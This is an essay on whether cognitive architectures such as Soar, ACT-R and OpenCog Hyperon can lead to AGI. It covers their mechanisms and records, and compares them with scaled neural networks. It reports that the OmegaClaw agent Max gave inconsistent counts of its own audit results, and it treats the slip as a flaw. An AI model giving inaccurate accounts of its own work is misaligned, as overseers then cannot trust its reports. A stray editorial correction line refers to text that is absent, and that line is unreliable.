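# Are cognitive architectures such as Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog a viable route to AGI?

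## What is a cognitive architecture, and how do Soar and ACT-R work?

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind. It specifies what memories the system has, how it decides what to do next and how it learns, and its builders intend this one design to support every kind of thinking the system does. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, and ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed with his colleagues. OpenCog is a later design with more varied parts.

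Some of these researchers want their architecture to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. There is no agreed test for AGI, so a claim to be partway there depends on which abilities the claimant chooses to list.

A cognitive architecture can't do anything until someone puts knowledge in its memories. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, defines an architecture as the "task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes, and applies an agent's knowledge". The knowledge itself is separate, and a common comparison treats the architecture as hardware and the knowledge for a given task as software. This separation makes it hard to judge an architecture by what its programs have done. When a Soar program flies a simulated jet, some of the credit belongs to Soar and some to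 whoever wrote down how to fly. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) also warns that programs built on an architecture typically show only some of the abilities the architecture should have in theory.

### Newell's argument

The case for cognitive architectures began as a complaint about psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), a commentary on a symposium of experimental papers, Newell praised the papers but asked what they would add up to. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were investigating and 24 either/or questions, such as serial or parallel processing and nature or nurture, that they hoped to settle by experiment. He thought the experiments settled almost nothing. For example, people who hear a different list in each ear find it easier to report one whole list and then the other than to report the items in pairs. Researchers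 had published some hundreds of papers over 18 years on why this happens, and Newell expected that the latest explanation wouldn't settle the question either.

He attributed the problem to people's ability to program their own behavior. The same person can do the same task by different methods, so predicting what a subject will do requires knowing the subject's goals, the structure of the task and the fixed structure of the subject's mental machinery. Theorists who build a separate model for each experiment can change that machinery to suit each one, for example by assuming one kind of short-term memory to explain word lists and another to explain mental arithmetic, even though the same person does both.

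One of Newell's remedies was a single program that performs many tasks, and Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) traces Soar to that idea. He made the full argument in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, which presented Soar as a candidate unified theory.

[Correction: delete the stray words "I find..." above; the paragraph ends at "such a theory."]

This argument is strong for psychology but shows less for AI. It supports building one system that does many things rather than separate programs, but it doesn't show that the system must have parts a psychologist would recognize.

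### One decision in Soar

Soar stores its skills as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory, which holds the information the system is currently using. Some rules propose operators, which are candidate steps such as a move in a game. Others add preferences about those operators, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C". All matching rules fire in parallel until they produce nothing new. A fixed procedure, rather than the rules themselves, then uses the preferences to select one operator.

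Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, traced this process on the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into a blank cell until they reach a target arrangement. After one move their run stood like this:

```
now        goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 _ 4      8 _ 4
7 6 5      7 6 5
```

Rules propose four operators: slide the 8 down, the 1 right, the 4 left or the 6 up. One rule gives the lowest rating to sliding the 6, because that would undo the previous move. Another favors any move that puts a tile into its final cell, but none of these moves does. The rules don't rank the three remaining operators against each other, so Soar reaches an impasse, meaning that its knowledge does not determine what to do next.

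Soar responds by opening a substate, a separate workspace that records the kind of impasse and links back to the original situation. The same rules and the same decision procedure operate inside it, so the program can now try each move on an imagined copy of the board. Suppose it has a rule for checking whether a move brings a tile nearer to its final cell. The 8 gets nearer, while the 1 and the 4 get farther away. The substate therefore produces a preference for sliding the 8, which breaks the tie, and Soar discards the substate. (The choice is correct: it is the first of the four moves that solve this board.)

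Soar learns new rules by chunking, which happens as the preference appears. Soar works backward through the rules that fired in the substate to find the features of the original board that the preference depended on. It then stores a new rule with those features as its conditions and the preference as its action. In a similar position later, the new rule fires at once and no impasse occurs.

How widely a learned rule applies depends on what the substate examined. In this example, the new rule refers only to the competing tiles, the blank and the target cells, so it would apply to many boards the program has never processed. If the program had compared whole boards instead, the rule would apply to little beyond this one. Chunking also carries errors of judgment from the substate into the new rule, and in 1987 Laird and his coauthors listed recovery from overgeneral rules among the things Soar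 could not yet do. According to Laird, a newer version produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but the rules can still be wrong if that reasoning is wrong.

Besides ties, Soar can reach an impasse when it has no operator to propose, or when it selects one, such as "fetch the cup", that no rule can carry out directly. In the second case, the substate breaks the job into smaller operators. Soar also plans through this mechanism rather than through a separate planning module. Later versions added reinforcement learning, memories for facts and for past episodes, and a system for spatial imagery.

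### Buffers, utility and memory in ACT-R

ACT-R has similar parts but much tighter limits. Separate modules handle vision, hearing, hand movements, speech, goals, the intermediate state of a problem, and the long-term storage of facts (declarative memory). Each module communicates through a buffer that holds a single chunk. A chunk in ACT-R is a stored fact, such as "three plus four is seven", and is unrelated to Soar's chunking. Production rules can test what is in the buffers but not what happens inside the modules.

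Only one rule fires at a time, roughly every 50 milliseconds. When several match, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility, after adding some random noise. Rewards then adjust the utility of the rules that led to them:

$$U_{new} = U_{old} + \alpha (R - U_{old})$$

Here R is the reward minus the time since the rule fired, and α sets the speed of learning. With α at 0.2, a rule with utility 4 that receives an R of 9 rises to utility 5. Over time, ACT-R more often selects the rules that lead to success quickly. It also merges pairs of rules that fire in sequence. If one rule requests the sum of three and four and the next uses the answer, practice yields a single rule with "seven" built in. That rule starts with low utility, and ACT-R has to re-create it many times before selecting it over the original rules, whereas Soar can use a new rule after one learning episode.

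The best-known part of ACT-R is its account of remembering. Each fact has a base-level activation B, which depends on how long ago each past use of the fact occurred:

$$B = \ln\left(\sum_j t_j^{-d}\right)$$

The t's are the times since each use, and d is a decay rate, usually 0.5. Facts related to the current contents of the buffers get an additional boost, which gives a total activation A. The time needed to recall the fact is then

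$$T = F e^{-A}$$

where F is a scaling constant. Take F as 1 second and ignore the boost, so that A equals B. For a fact used 10 and 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.316 + 0.100 = 0.416, B is about −0.88, and recall takes about 2.4 seconds. One more use a second ago adds 1 to the sum and cuts the time to about 0.7 seconds. If instead nobody uses the fact for another 1,000 seconds, the formula gives about 16 seconds, though modelers normally set a threshold of activation below which recall simply fails. The idea behind the equation is that recent and frequent use is a good guide to whether a fact will be useful again.

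### Two different aims

In their 1987 paper, Laird and colleagues said they wanted Soar to work on the full range of tasks, from routine ones to extremely difficult open-ended problems, and to learn about all aspects of them. They also said that it "realizes the capabilities of a general intelligence only in part". The capabilities they listed as missing included deliberate planning, acquiring new tasks automatically and interacting with an external environment.

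In his 2007 book on ACT-R, Anderson posed a question about people that is also the book's title: *How Can the Human Mind Occur in the Physical Universe?* Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes ACT-R's primary goal as modeling human behavior and Soar's as developing general AI agents, but notes that each has also been used for the other purpose.

The designs reflect this difference in aims. Soar's working memory can grow without limit, which makes complex agents easier to build. ACT-R has only a handful of buffers, so a model has to keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and fetching them back. This is inconvenient for an engineer but may suit a psychologist, since people also have trouble holding things in mind. ACT-R's successes therefore bear on AGI only indirectly, as evidence about how one generally intelligent system, the human being,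 might work.

### What the systems have done

The largest Soar programs date from the 1990s. TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot, has more than 8,000 rules. It and a helicopter version flew all the US tactical air missions for those aircraft in large military simulations, changing plans in flight and communicating in standard military language. This is good evidence that Soar can coordinate a great deal of expertise in real time. It is very little evidence that Soar can acquire expertise, because programmers wrote TacAir-Soar's flying knowledge by hand.

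Rosie, a Soar agent under development since 2011, is the better test of learning. A human instructor explains a task in ordinary but restricted English, and Rosie generalizes from a single teaching session. It has learned over 60 games and puzzles this way, including tic-tac-toe, Sudoku and river-crossing problems. For these it learns the goals, the legal moves and the meaning of terms such as "captured". It has also learned delivery and patrol tasks on mobile robots. But Rosie starts with a lot of hand-written knowledge about language and about how to learn from instruction, and Laird says it cannot get very far without close human guidance.

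Even small demonstrations need some hand-written rules. The eight-puzzle program used nine task-specific rules in addition to the 52 general-purpose ones that came with Soar.

Laird has also graded Soar on capabilities he considers important for human-like agents, drawn partly from Newell. Of the 15 he rated, eight got a "yes", including real-time operation and reasoning about the past and future. Five got a "partial", including language and learning from experience. Two got a "no": a sense of self, and core and commonsense knowledge. He cautioned that showing a capability in a few agents does not establish that it is broad enough for any task, so a harsher judge would change many of the grades to "partial". After 40 years of work on Soar, he wrote, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". Above all, he misses the ability to start from the architecture and some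 innate knowledge and bootstrap up to broad competence. His doubts deserve more weight than the eight "yes" grades, because few people have more reason to be generous to Soar.

ACT-R's record consists mostly of fits to human data. Its activation equations have fit such data well, including outside ACT-R. A Soar model that used them was tested on a word-association task in which people see, for instance, "swiss", "cake" and "cottage" and must find "cheese". The model's results matched how difficult people found the problems relative to one another, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

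For brain-imaging studies, researchers have tied each ACT-R module to a small region of the brain. Declarative memory, for example, is assigned a block of left prefrontal cortex about 15 by 15 by 12 millimeters. *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* explains that researchers assume blood-oxygen signals rise in a region whenever its module is active. A model of a task therefore predicts when each region should respond, as well as how quickly and accurately people should answer. The real test is how well the model predicts the relative timing of the response peaks and the relative size of the responses across conditions. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), these predictions follow from the model with no free parameters, whereas researchers estimate the shape of the response separately for each region.

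Here too, a person supplies the starting knowledge. *A computational cognitive model of self-efficacy and daily adherence in mHealth* describes modelers specifying what an ACT-R model knows before it begins to learn. A good fit therefore supports the architecture and the modeler's guess about the subject's method together, rather than either one separately. This is close to the problem that originally worried Newell.

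### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a longtime ACT-R researcher, proposed that the leading architectures had converged. Their Common Model of Cognition has a central working memory connected to perception, movement, a declarative memory and a procedural memory, the long-term store of skills. Procedural memory selects one action per cycle, and complex thought consists of long sequences of cycles. The model's proposers compared their effort to the Standard Model of particle physics in Route Fifty's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding* (2022), and described the earlier proliferation of architectures as a problem for "finding a coherent path to AGI".

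Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the model against the brain in 2021, using scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project. They matched the five components to brain regions: working memory to the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory to the basal ganglia, declarative memory to the hippocampus and nearby areas, and perception and action to sensory and motor areas. They then used dynamic causal modeling, which in its simplest form describes brain activity with the equation

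$$\frac{dy}{dt} = Ay + Cx$$

where y is the activity of the regions, x is the events of the task, C is the effect of those events, and A specifies which regions influence which others. Each theory of how the brain is organized amounts to a different pattern of permitted connections in A, and the researchers can ask which pattern best accounts for the scans.

*The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) describes six rivals to the Common Model. Three were hub-and-spoke designs, in which all traffic passes through one region, and three were hierarchies running from perception up to action. The Common Model beat them across tasks as different as language, mathematics and social inference. The 2022 study repeated the comparison on 168 people at rest, and the Common Model won again, with odds of more than 10^250 to 1 in its favor over each rival.

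Those odds are less decisive than they look because they compare the Common Model with only six alternatives. Sibert and colleagues note that the method cannot infer an architecture from data, and that the Common Model is roughly the hub-and-spoke design centered on working memory, plus a direct link from perception to action. The details of how the components connect are also unsettled. In *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues (2022) studied 111 people, 70 of them with Parkinson's disease, and found that models in which the basal ganglia regulate signals into the prefrontal cortex fit better than models in which they drive it directly.

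The researchers who proposed the model consider it unfinished. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) would add modules for emotion and for assessing the system's own state. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) would extend the model to cover reasoning about one's own thinking. It proposes three features rather than a new module: each existing module would report its status to working memory (a failed retrieval, say, or a feeling that a word is familiar), the system would keep a record of past episodes, and it would be able to represent imagined situations without confusing them with the present one. In one example, an instructor tells a robot that it put away the leftovers inefficiently. The robot replays the episode, finds that it kept closing the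 refrigerator only to open it again, and learns to leave the door open until it has finished. Soar already has versions of all three features, while ACT-R has them only in part.

This agreement doesn't show that the design is enough for AGI, since Soar and ACT-R both fit the Common Model and neither is generally intelligent. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the model as incomplete, containing only what the community agrees is necessary for human-like cognition. The agreement is also not fully independent evidence, because both architectures grew out of the same tradition of production systems and Soar took its activation mechanism from ACT-R. Even a perfect match to the brain at the level of five large regions would leave out how those regions represent and learn things, which could be most of the difficulty.

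A defender can reply that the architecture may be nearly right and just lack knowledge, since a human adult has had decades to fill the same kinds of memory. Laird leaves that possibility open in the case of common sense. He writes that Soar may lack a large enough body of innate knowledge, that its memories and learning mechanisms may be unable to represent and acquire such knowledge, or both.

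## Why do Goertzel and the AGI conference community favour integrated designs?

Laird left open whether Soar lacks knowledge or the right mechanisms. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training who has led several AGI projects since the 1990s, thinks any system built around one method lacks the right mechanisms. In his view, a mind needs several very different ways of reasoning and learning, all working on the same memory, because each regularly gets stuck where another could continue. He calls this mutual help "cognitive synergy".

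### Cognitive synergy

The argument for integrated designs starts from the size of the search each method faces. A logical reasoner has too many possible inferences, a system that evolves programs has too many candidate programs, and a pattern finder has too many candidate patterns. Goertzel doesn't expect any of these methods to solve its own problem, but he expects them to get stuck at different points in their searches.

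Suppose a logical reasoner has 1,000 facts and ten rules of inference, each of which combines two facts. It has about 5 million possible first steps and about 25 trillion two-step paths. Someone asks whether Bob is helpful. An attention system raises the importance of the facts about Bob and about helpfulness, then passes some of that importance to linked facts. If the reasoner considers only the 20 most important facts, 1,900 first steps remain. A pattern miner searching the same memory has found that people listed as nice are usually also listed as helpful, which gives the reasoner a new premise. The system can also mine its records of past reasoning. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020) describes using such records to estimate how likely a step is to be useful after the steps taken so far.

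This helps only if the attention system picks the right 20 facts. If it ranks the crucial fact twenty-first, the reasoner is still stuck, now because it lacks that fact.

In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), Goertzel proposes measuring the synergy between two processes by how often exactly one of them is stuck, with no available step likely to bring the system much closer to its goals. Two nearly identical processes score low because they get stuck at the same time. He also conjectures that processes that work well together must be similar enough to translate each other's intermediate results with little computation. Synergy is therefore measurable in principle, but Goertzel reports no measurements and calls his argument that OpenCog would show synergy somewhat "hand-wavy".

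Two small experiments tested logical inference combined with attention allocation. In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014) ran OpenCog's versions of both on two standard test problems. The reasoner performed adequately, and attention added little. In *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) reported synergy between inference and attention on what they called "a very simple logical inference problem". The argument for integration is about searches too large for one method, so the evidence needs to come from hard problems, which neither experiment used.

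### From OpenCog to Hyperon

Goertzel and his collaborators released OpenCog as open-source software in 2008. Its successor, OpenCog Hyperon, keeps the central idea of a shared graph memory called the Atomspace. Links in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes, rather than just two as in an ordinary graph, and can also point to other links. This lets the memory hold statements about other statements, including ones about the system's own reasoning.

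Several processes work on this memory:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draw conclusions from uncertain statements.
- Economic attention allocation gives each item a short-term importance, which guides processing time, and a long-term importance, which decides whether the item stays in fast memory. *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) describes OpenCog's method of spreading these values as a crude, cheap substitute for an optimal calculation that would be "insanely expensive".
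- Evolutionary learning breeds small programs, keeping and varying those that do best.
- Predictive-coding networks are neural networks that learn by predicting activity and correcting the errors locally, rather than by sending one error signal back through the whole network. Goertzel expects them to be better at learning continually without losing old skills.

The original OpenCog had most of these parts, but it was slow and hard to use, and it couldn't keep up when developers connected it to a modern neural-network library. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a nearly complete rewrite that can spread the Atomspace over many machines and let other components query a neural network as if it were part of the graph.

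Hyperon's main novelty is a programming language, MeTTa. One example program stores the facts that Fritz croaks and eats flies, along with rules that anything that does both is a frog and that frogs are green. When queried for something green, it works backward through the rules and returns Fritz. The rules are themselves entries in the Atomspace, so Hyperon can search them, reason about them and rewrite them, which it could not easily do with code in an ordinary language.

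The rewrite didn't solve the problem that motivates the whole design, which is how to choose the next inference. *OpenCog Hyperon* still lists this as PLN's biggest challenge. Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, adds the challenges of giving the Atomspace as much information as language models absorb and avoiding the brittleness of older symbolic systems.

### OmegaClaw and the evidence so far

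The most visible product of Hyperon is OmegaClaw, an agent that runs continuously, remembers past conversations and can change its own code. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from a partner company, its control loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa, and a language model decides when to call on the logical reasoners. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026), Goertzel describes the Hyperon layer as thin and the agent as "not yet human-level AGI". It still lacks sophisticated inference control and the predictive-coding networks.

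Goertzel's main evidence is one dialogue. Colleagues had earlier asked an OmegaClaw agent named Max to audit seven of its beliefs about itself. Goertzel then gave Max a mathematical paper, written largely by language models, on why honesty benefits agents that can reflect on themselves. Max objected that an agent can't correct a false belief it can't detect. It cited the audit, saying that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that only a colleague's challenge had exposed them. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about scheduled audits. In its next message, Max said the colleague had caught two of the seven rather than five, and used that figure to estimate a quantity in the theorem at 0.286.

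Goertzel treats the estimate as a sign that the agent was connecting mathematics to its own experience, and doesn't mention that the counts disagree. The slip is small, but it matters because reliable memory is one of the main things the Hyperon layer is supposed to add. The objection was good, but a language model given the same paper and some notes about the audit might have made it too. A few days later, Max wrote that it had built the audit code but wasn't yet running it in its main loop.

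OmegaClaw appears to have no published benchmark results, and no comparison with the same agent minus its Hyperon layer. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written the week after the 2026 AGI conference, Goertzel acknowledges that his team doesn't yet have a set of tests. He proposes to build one and then add mechanisms one at a time, testing them singly and in combination to separate real synergy from the contribution of each part. He also says that "one impressive demonstration" would not be enough evidence, so the dialogue with Max isn't enough by his standard.

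Goertzel's forecasts are much bolder than this record. In a 2024 talk, he considered 2029 or 2030 most likely for human-level AGI and 2027 possible, according to Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. In January 2026, he called AGI that year "possible, not probable" in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*. In May 2026, he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that human-level AGI could arrive in 12 to 18 months but "could easily be 36-48 months instead", a range from mid-2027 to mid-2030. His dates have hardly slipped in two years, though in 2006 he gave a talk on reaching the singularity in ten years if people really tried. These forecasts are about the whole field, so a correct date wouldn't vindicate Hyperon if someone else's scaled-up language model reached AGI first.

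### Six other designs

Other researchers in this community start from different ideas about what a mind most needs. LIDA, CLARION and MicroPsi combine several mechanisms taken from psychology, while Sigma and NARS are designed to produce many abilities from a single mechanism. AERA's designer wants the system to build most of itself.

**LIDA**, by Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, implements Bernard Baars's global workspace theory of consciousness. Many small processes run in parallel, and groups of them compete to bring something to the system's attention. Several times a second, the system sends the winning content to every other process and uses it to guide action and learning. The argument for sending it to all of them is that the system can't predict which ones will be useful for a new problem. The best practical demonstration came from LIDA's predecessor, IDA, which found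 new postings for US Navy sailors, negotiating with them by email while checking the Navy's rules and databases. IDA lacked the learning mechanisms that LIDA later added.

**CLARION**, by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, separates skills that people can't put into words from rules that they can. A neural network learns the skill by trial and error. When one of its actions succeeds, CLARION writes an explicit rule for that situation, broadens the rule if it keeps working and narrows it if it fails. CLARION can also turn instructions into practiced skill. In 2001 Sun, Edward Merrill and Todd Peterson compared CLARION with people learning to steer a simulated submarine through a minefield by sonar, and found some similarities in how the two learned. This is good evidence that rules can be learned from skill, but the task is narrow.

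Joscha Bach's **MicroPsi** treats needs as the starting point for thinking. It builds on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory that an agent has physical needs such as energy, social needs such as belonging, and cognitive needs such as competence and reducing uncertainty. Unmet needs produce urges, which compete to set goals. Emotions are system-wide settings for arousal, how finely the agent perceives things and how easily it switches goals. An agent in danger might perceive less detail and act faster. In the main demonstrations, simulated creatures explore an island and keep themselves fed and safe. This shows how motivation can organize behavior, but little about advanced reasoning. Bach has since become more favorable to deep learning. He has called the scaling of neural networks a brute-force approach, but has said in interviews that he can't rule out that it will reach AGI.

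Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's creators, developed **Sigma** after he came to think that Soar had accumulated too many separate modules. Sigma represents nearly everything as a factor graph, which breaks a complicated function of many variables into a product of simpler ones. Nodes in the graph pass messages to each other until the messages stop changing. Rules, factual memory, perception and learning are different graphs that run under this same procedure. In 2015, Volkan Ustun and Rosenbloom used Sigma to build a virtual human that combined rule-based decisions, reinforcement learning, mapping of its surroundings and reasoning about another character's mind. It is still unclear whether Sigma can be fast enough, since a general procedure may handle each task more slowly than a specialized one.

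**NARS**, by Pei Wang of Temple University, begins with the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or computing resources. It therefore can't treat any belief as final or search every possibility. NARS gives each belief two numbers,

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

where w is the total amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part that supports the belief, and k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose NARS has met ten birds and nine could fly. The frequency f of "birds fly" is 0.9, and the confidence c is 10/11, or 0.91. It then meets ten more, of which only five can fly. Now f falls to 14/20, or 0.7, while c rises to 20/21, or 0.95. NARS has become more confident of a less favorable belief, and c can never reach 1.

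The same approach determines what NARS works on. Wang's Temple University lecture notes, *Memory and Control*, describe a store from which the system draws tasks and beliefs at random, favoring those with high priority. Attention is thus part of the basic reasoning cycle, whereas in Hyperon it is a separate component. In the best-known application of NARS, a neural network tracked people and vehicles on street cameras, and NARS reasoned about what they were doing, for example to flag jaywalkers. NARS worked in real time on messy input there, but much of the perception relied on a method developed by others.

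**AERA**, by Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and colleagues, starts from a small hand-written seed and builds its own models of what causes what, keeping those that predict well and discarding the rest. Thórisson argues that a generally intelligent system would be too complicated for people to build and connect its parts, as they must in every design above. In its main demonstration, AERA watched two people act out a television interview about recycling for about 20 hours, and learned the turn-taking, gestures and simple sentences it needed to take either role. It learned more from less hand-written knowledge than most of these systems have been shown to, though the vocabulary was small and the subject narrow.

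### What the community disagrees about

Many of these researchers meet at the AGI Conference, which the AGI Society, chaired by Goertzel, has held since 2008. It draws over 500 people a year, including those online. The conference's speakers have included people with no attachment to cognitive architectures, such as Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The society's open-access *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* publishes both system designs and arguments about what intelligence is.

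The members haven't settled that last question. In 1991 Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, though he has since become less attached to having a single definition. Wang defines it as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, so a system that achieves a lot through unlimited computation wouldn't qualify. When Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model in question, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a long list of proposed tests rather than a single agreed one.

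The deepest disagreement is over whether to integrate many methods or find one principle. Wang worked with Goertzel on an earlier system and then continued with NARS alone. He objects that numbers and symbols have different meanings in components built on different theories, so integrating the components leaves the hard part undone. Marcus Hutter, another regular speaker, goes furthest toward a single principle. His AIXI is one equation for an ideally intelligent agent, but no computer could run it. Goertzel replies to this kind of theory that real minds need several methods because their resources are limited.

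Goertzel concedes that tuning dozens of components at once is "an intractable global optimization problem", which is why he now wants to add them one by one. But he also thinks that 20 mechanisms together may do what no 19 of them could. The failure of a partial system could never count against that claim alone, but he also makes a testable prediction that each worthwhile component will improve some measurable ability when it is added.

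The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. Goertzel has looked for a common mathematical form underlying his different algorithms, so that one efficient implementation could work for them all. Patrick Hammer, the first developer of OmegaClaw, also works on NARS. OmegaClaw includes both PLN and Wang's logic, and the language model selects which one to use.

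## Has the scaling of neural networks made these architectures obsolete?

OmegaClaw depends on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns by predicting text, to decide when to use logic. LLMs became capable largely through scaling, which means using more computation, data and parameters. Scaling has clearly overtaken Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog as a way of building one system that can do many things. It is less clear that the builders of these architectures were wrong about which kinds of memory, learning and control a general intelligence needs.

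### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument against building in theories of the mind in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. Adding it does help at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more than the length of a typical project, far more of it becomes available. General methods that can use it, mainly search and learning, then overtake the hand-built systems. The built-in knowledge can even make a system too complicated to benefit from the extra computation.

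Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while many researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should stop building in simple accounts of things like space and objects, and supply only general methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

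A defender of Soar could accept all of this, since an architecture is supposed to be general machinery without the content. The lesson counts heavily against TacAir-Soar's 8,000 hand-written rules, but less against chunking or ACT-R's utility learning, which are general learning methods.

But Sutton also cares about whether a method keeps improving as computation grows, and Soar does badly by that standard. Through chunking, it can learn only what it can derive from its existing rules. With a thousand times more computing power, Soar could search much further through a puzzle, but it wouldn't learn anything about refrigerators unless someone also gave it the relevant experience and a way to learn from it. An LLM given more text and computation gets better at predicting everything the text covers.

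The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied to Sutton within a week that the winning methods also contain a lot of human ingenuity. For example, the networks that transformed image recognition have a hand-designed structure that lets them recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's lesson is more plausible as a claim that the structure worth building in is the kind that helps a system use more data and computation.

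Sutton doesn't think LLMs are the answer either. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say rather than learning from the consequences of their own actions. He has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He isn't against architectures as such, and in 2022 he proposed a common model of an intelligent agent with four parts: perception, a policy for acting, an estimate of how good a situation is, and a model of what actions lead to. This model has far fewer parts than Soar, and the agent learns the content of each one.

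### What neural networks can now do

In the AGI Society's September 2026 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It still fails many practical tasks, scoring 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

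Within days of the claims that Astra was AGI, OpenAI announced that another of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open problem in mathematics about whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. That model is more capable than Astra, which OpenAI used to formalize and verify the proof. The society therefore cautions against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several.

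No classical architecture appears to have comparable results. Soar learned 60 games and puzzles from instruction, which was a real achievement, but some were as simple as tic-tac-toe. Companies have spent vastly more on neural networks than anyone has spent on Soar, but they did so because they had a method that turned money into ability. Nobody has an equally good plan for spending a billion dollars on Soar. The only plan so far would be to hire a great many people to write rules.

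Benchmark scores exaggerate how much real work neural systems can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates of how long a task a model can complete. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI has already arrived, but it adds little to the case for the classical architectures, which lag behind neural systems on both benchmarks and real work.

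### More mechanisms, less breadth

Rosenbloom (2025), who worked on both Soar and Sigma, compares cognitive and generative architectures in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, first as bare architectures and then as full systems with all their knowledge. The bare cognitive architectures support a wider range of abilities, because they have richer memories, more ways of learning and more ability to reason about their own reasoning. The generative architectures are simpler and easier to express in a few equations. Once the knowledge is included, the generative systems have the wider range. He writes that any single generative system has "a huge power advantage" over any individual cognitive system, where power means the range of problems it can handle.

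He also thinks this is why useful benchmarks for cognitive architectures have had "essentially no success". Each architecture lacks different capabilities, so few tasks can be used to test all of them, whereas generative systems are broad enough to be tested on the same tasks.

Rosenbloom suggests that it may be easier to start with breadth and then improve accuracy than to do the reverse. His example is Centaur, which researchers made by further training a version of the language model Llama 3 on the results of 160 psychological experiments. Its breadth comes close to that of the single program for many tasks that Newell wanted. It is much less satisfying as a theory, because its knowledge is stored in parameters that nobody can read the way they can read a production rule.

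The mechanisms that cognitive architectures have and neural systems lack matter only if AGI needs them and neural systems can't acquire them. Rosenbloom says that the gaps in generative architectures, especially in deliberate reasoning and online learning (learning while in use), may reflect immaturity or a more inherent limitation.

LLMs have become much better at deliberate reasoning. In 2025 Rosenbloom credited them with only limited forms of it, such as writing out intermediate steps. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. It would be hard to argue that a system able to solve the Navier–Stokes problem is merely reacting rather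 than deliberating.

The improvement may still depend on what developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, which showed no speed-up, was based on a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that training hadn't focused on.

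Online learning has improved much less. An LLM can pick up a new game from an explanation, much as Rosie does, but its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It loses the skill once the explanation is gone, unless the surrounding software has saved some notes. Goertzel dismisses this kind of memory as "hacking scaffolding". Soar, by contrast, adds a lasting rule after one episode. I think this is the strongest remaining argument for the classical designs, though nobody has shown Soar learning this way across nearly as wide a range of tasks as an LLM can handle.

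### Have the returns to scaling flattened?

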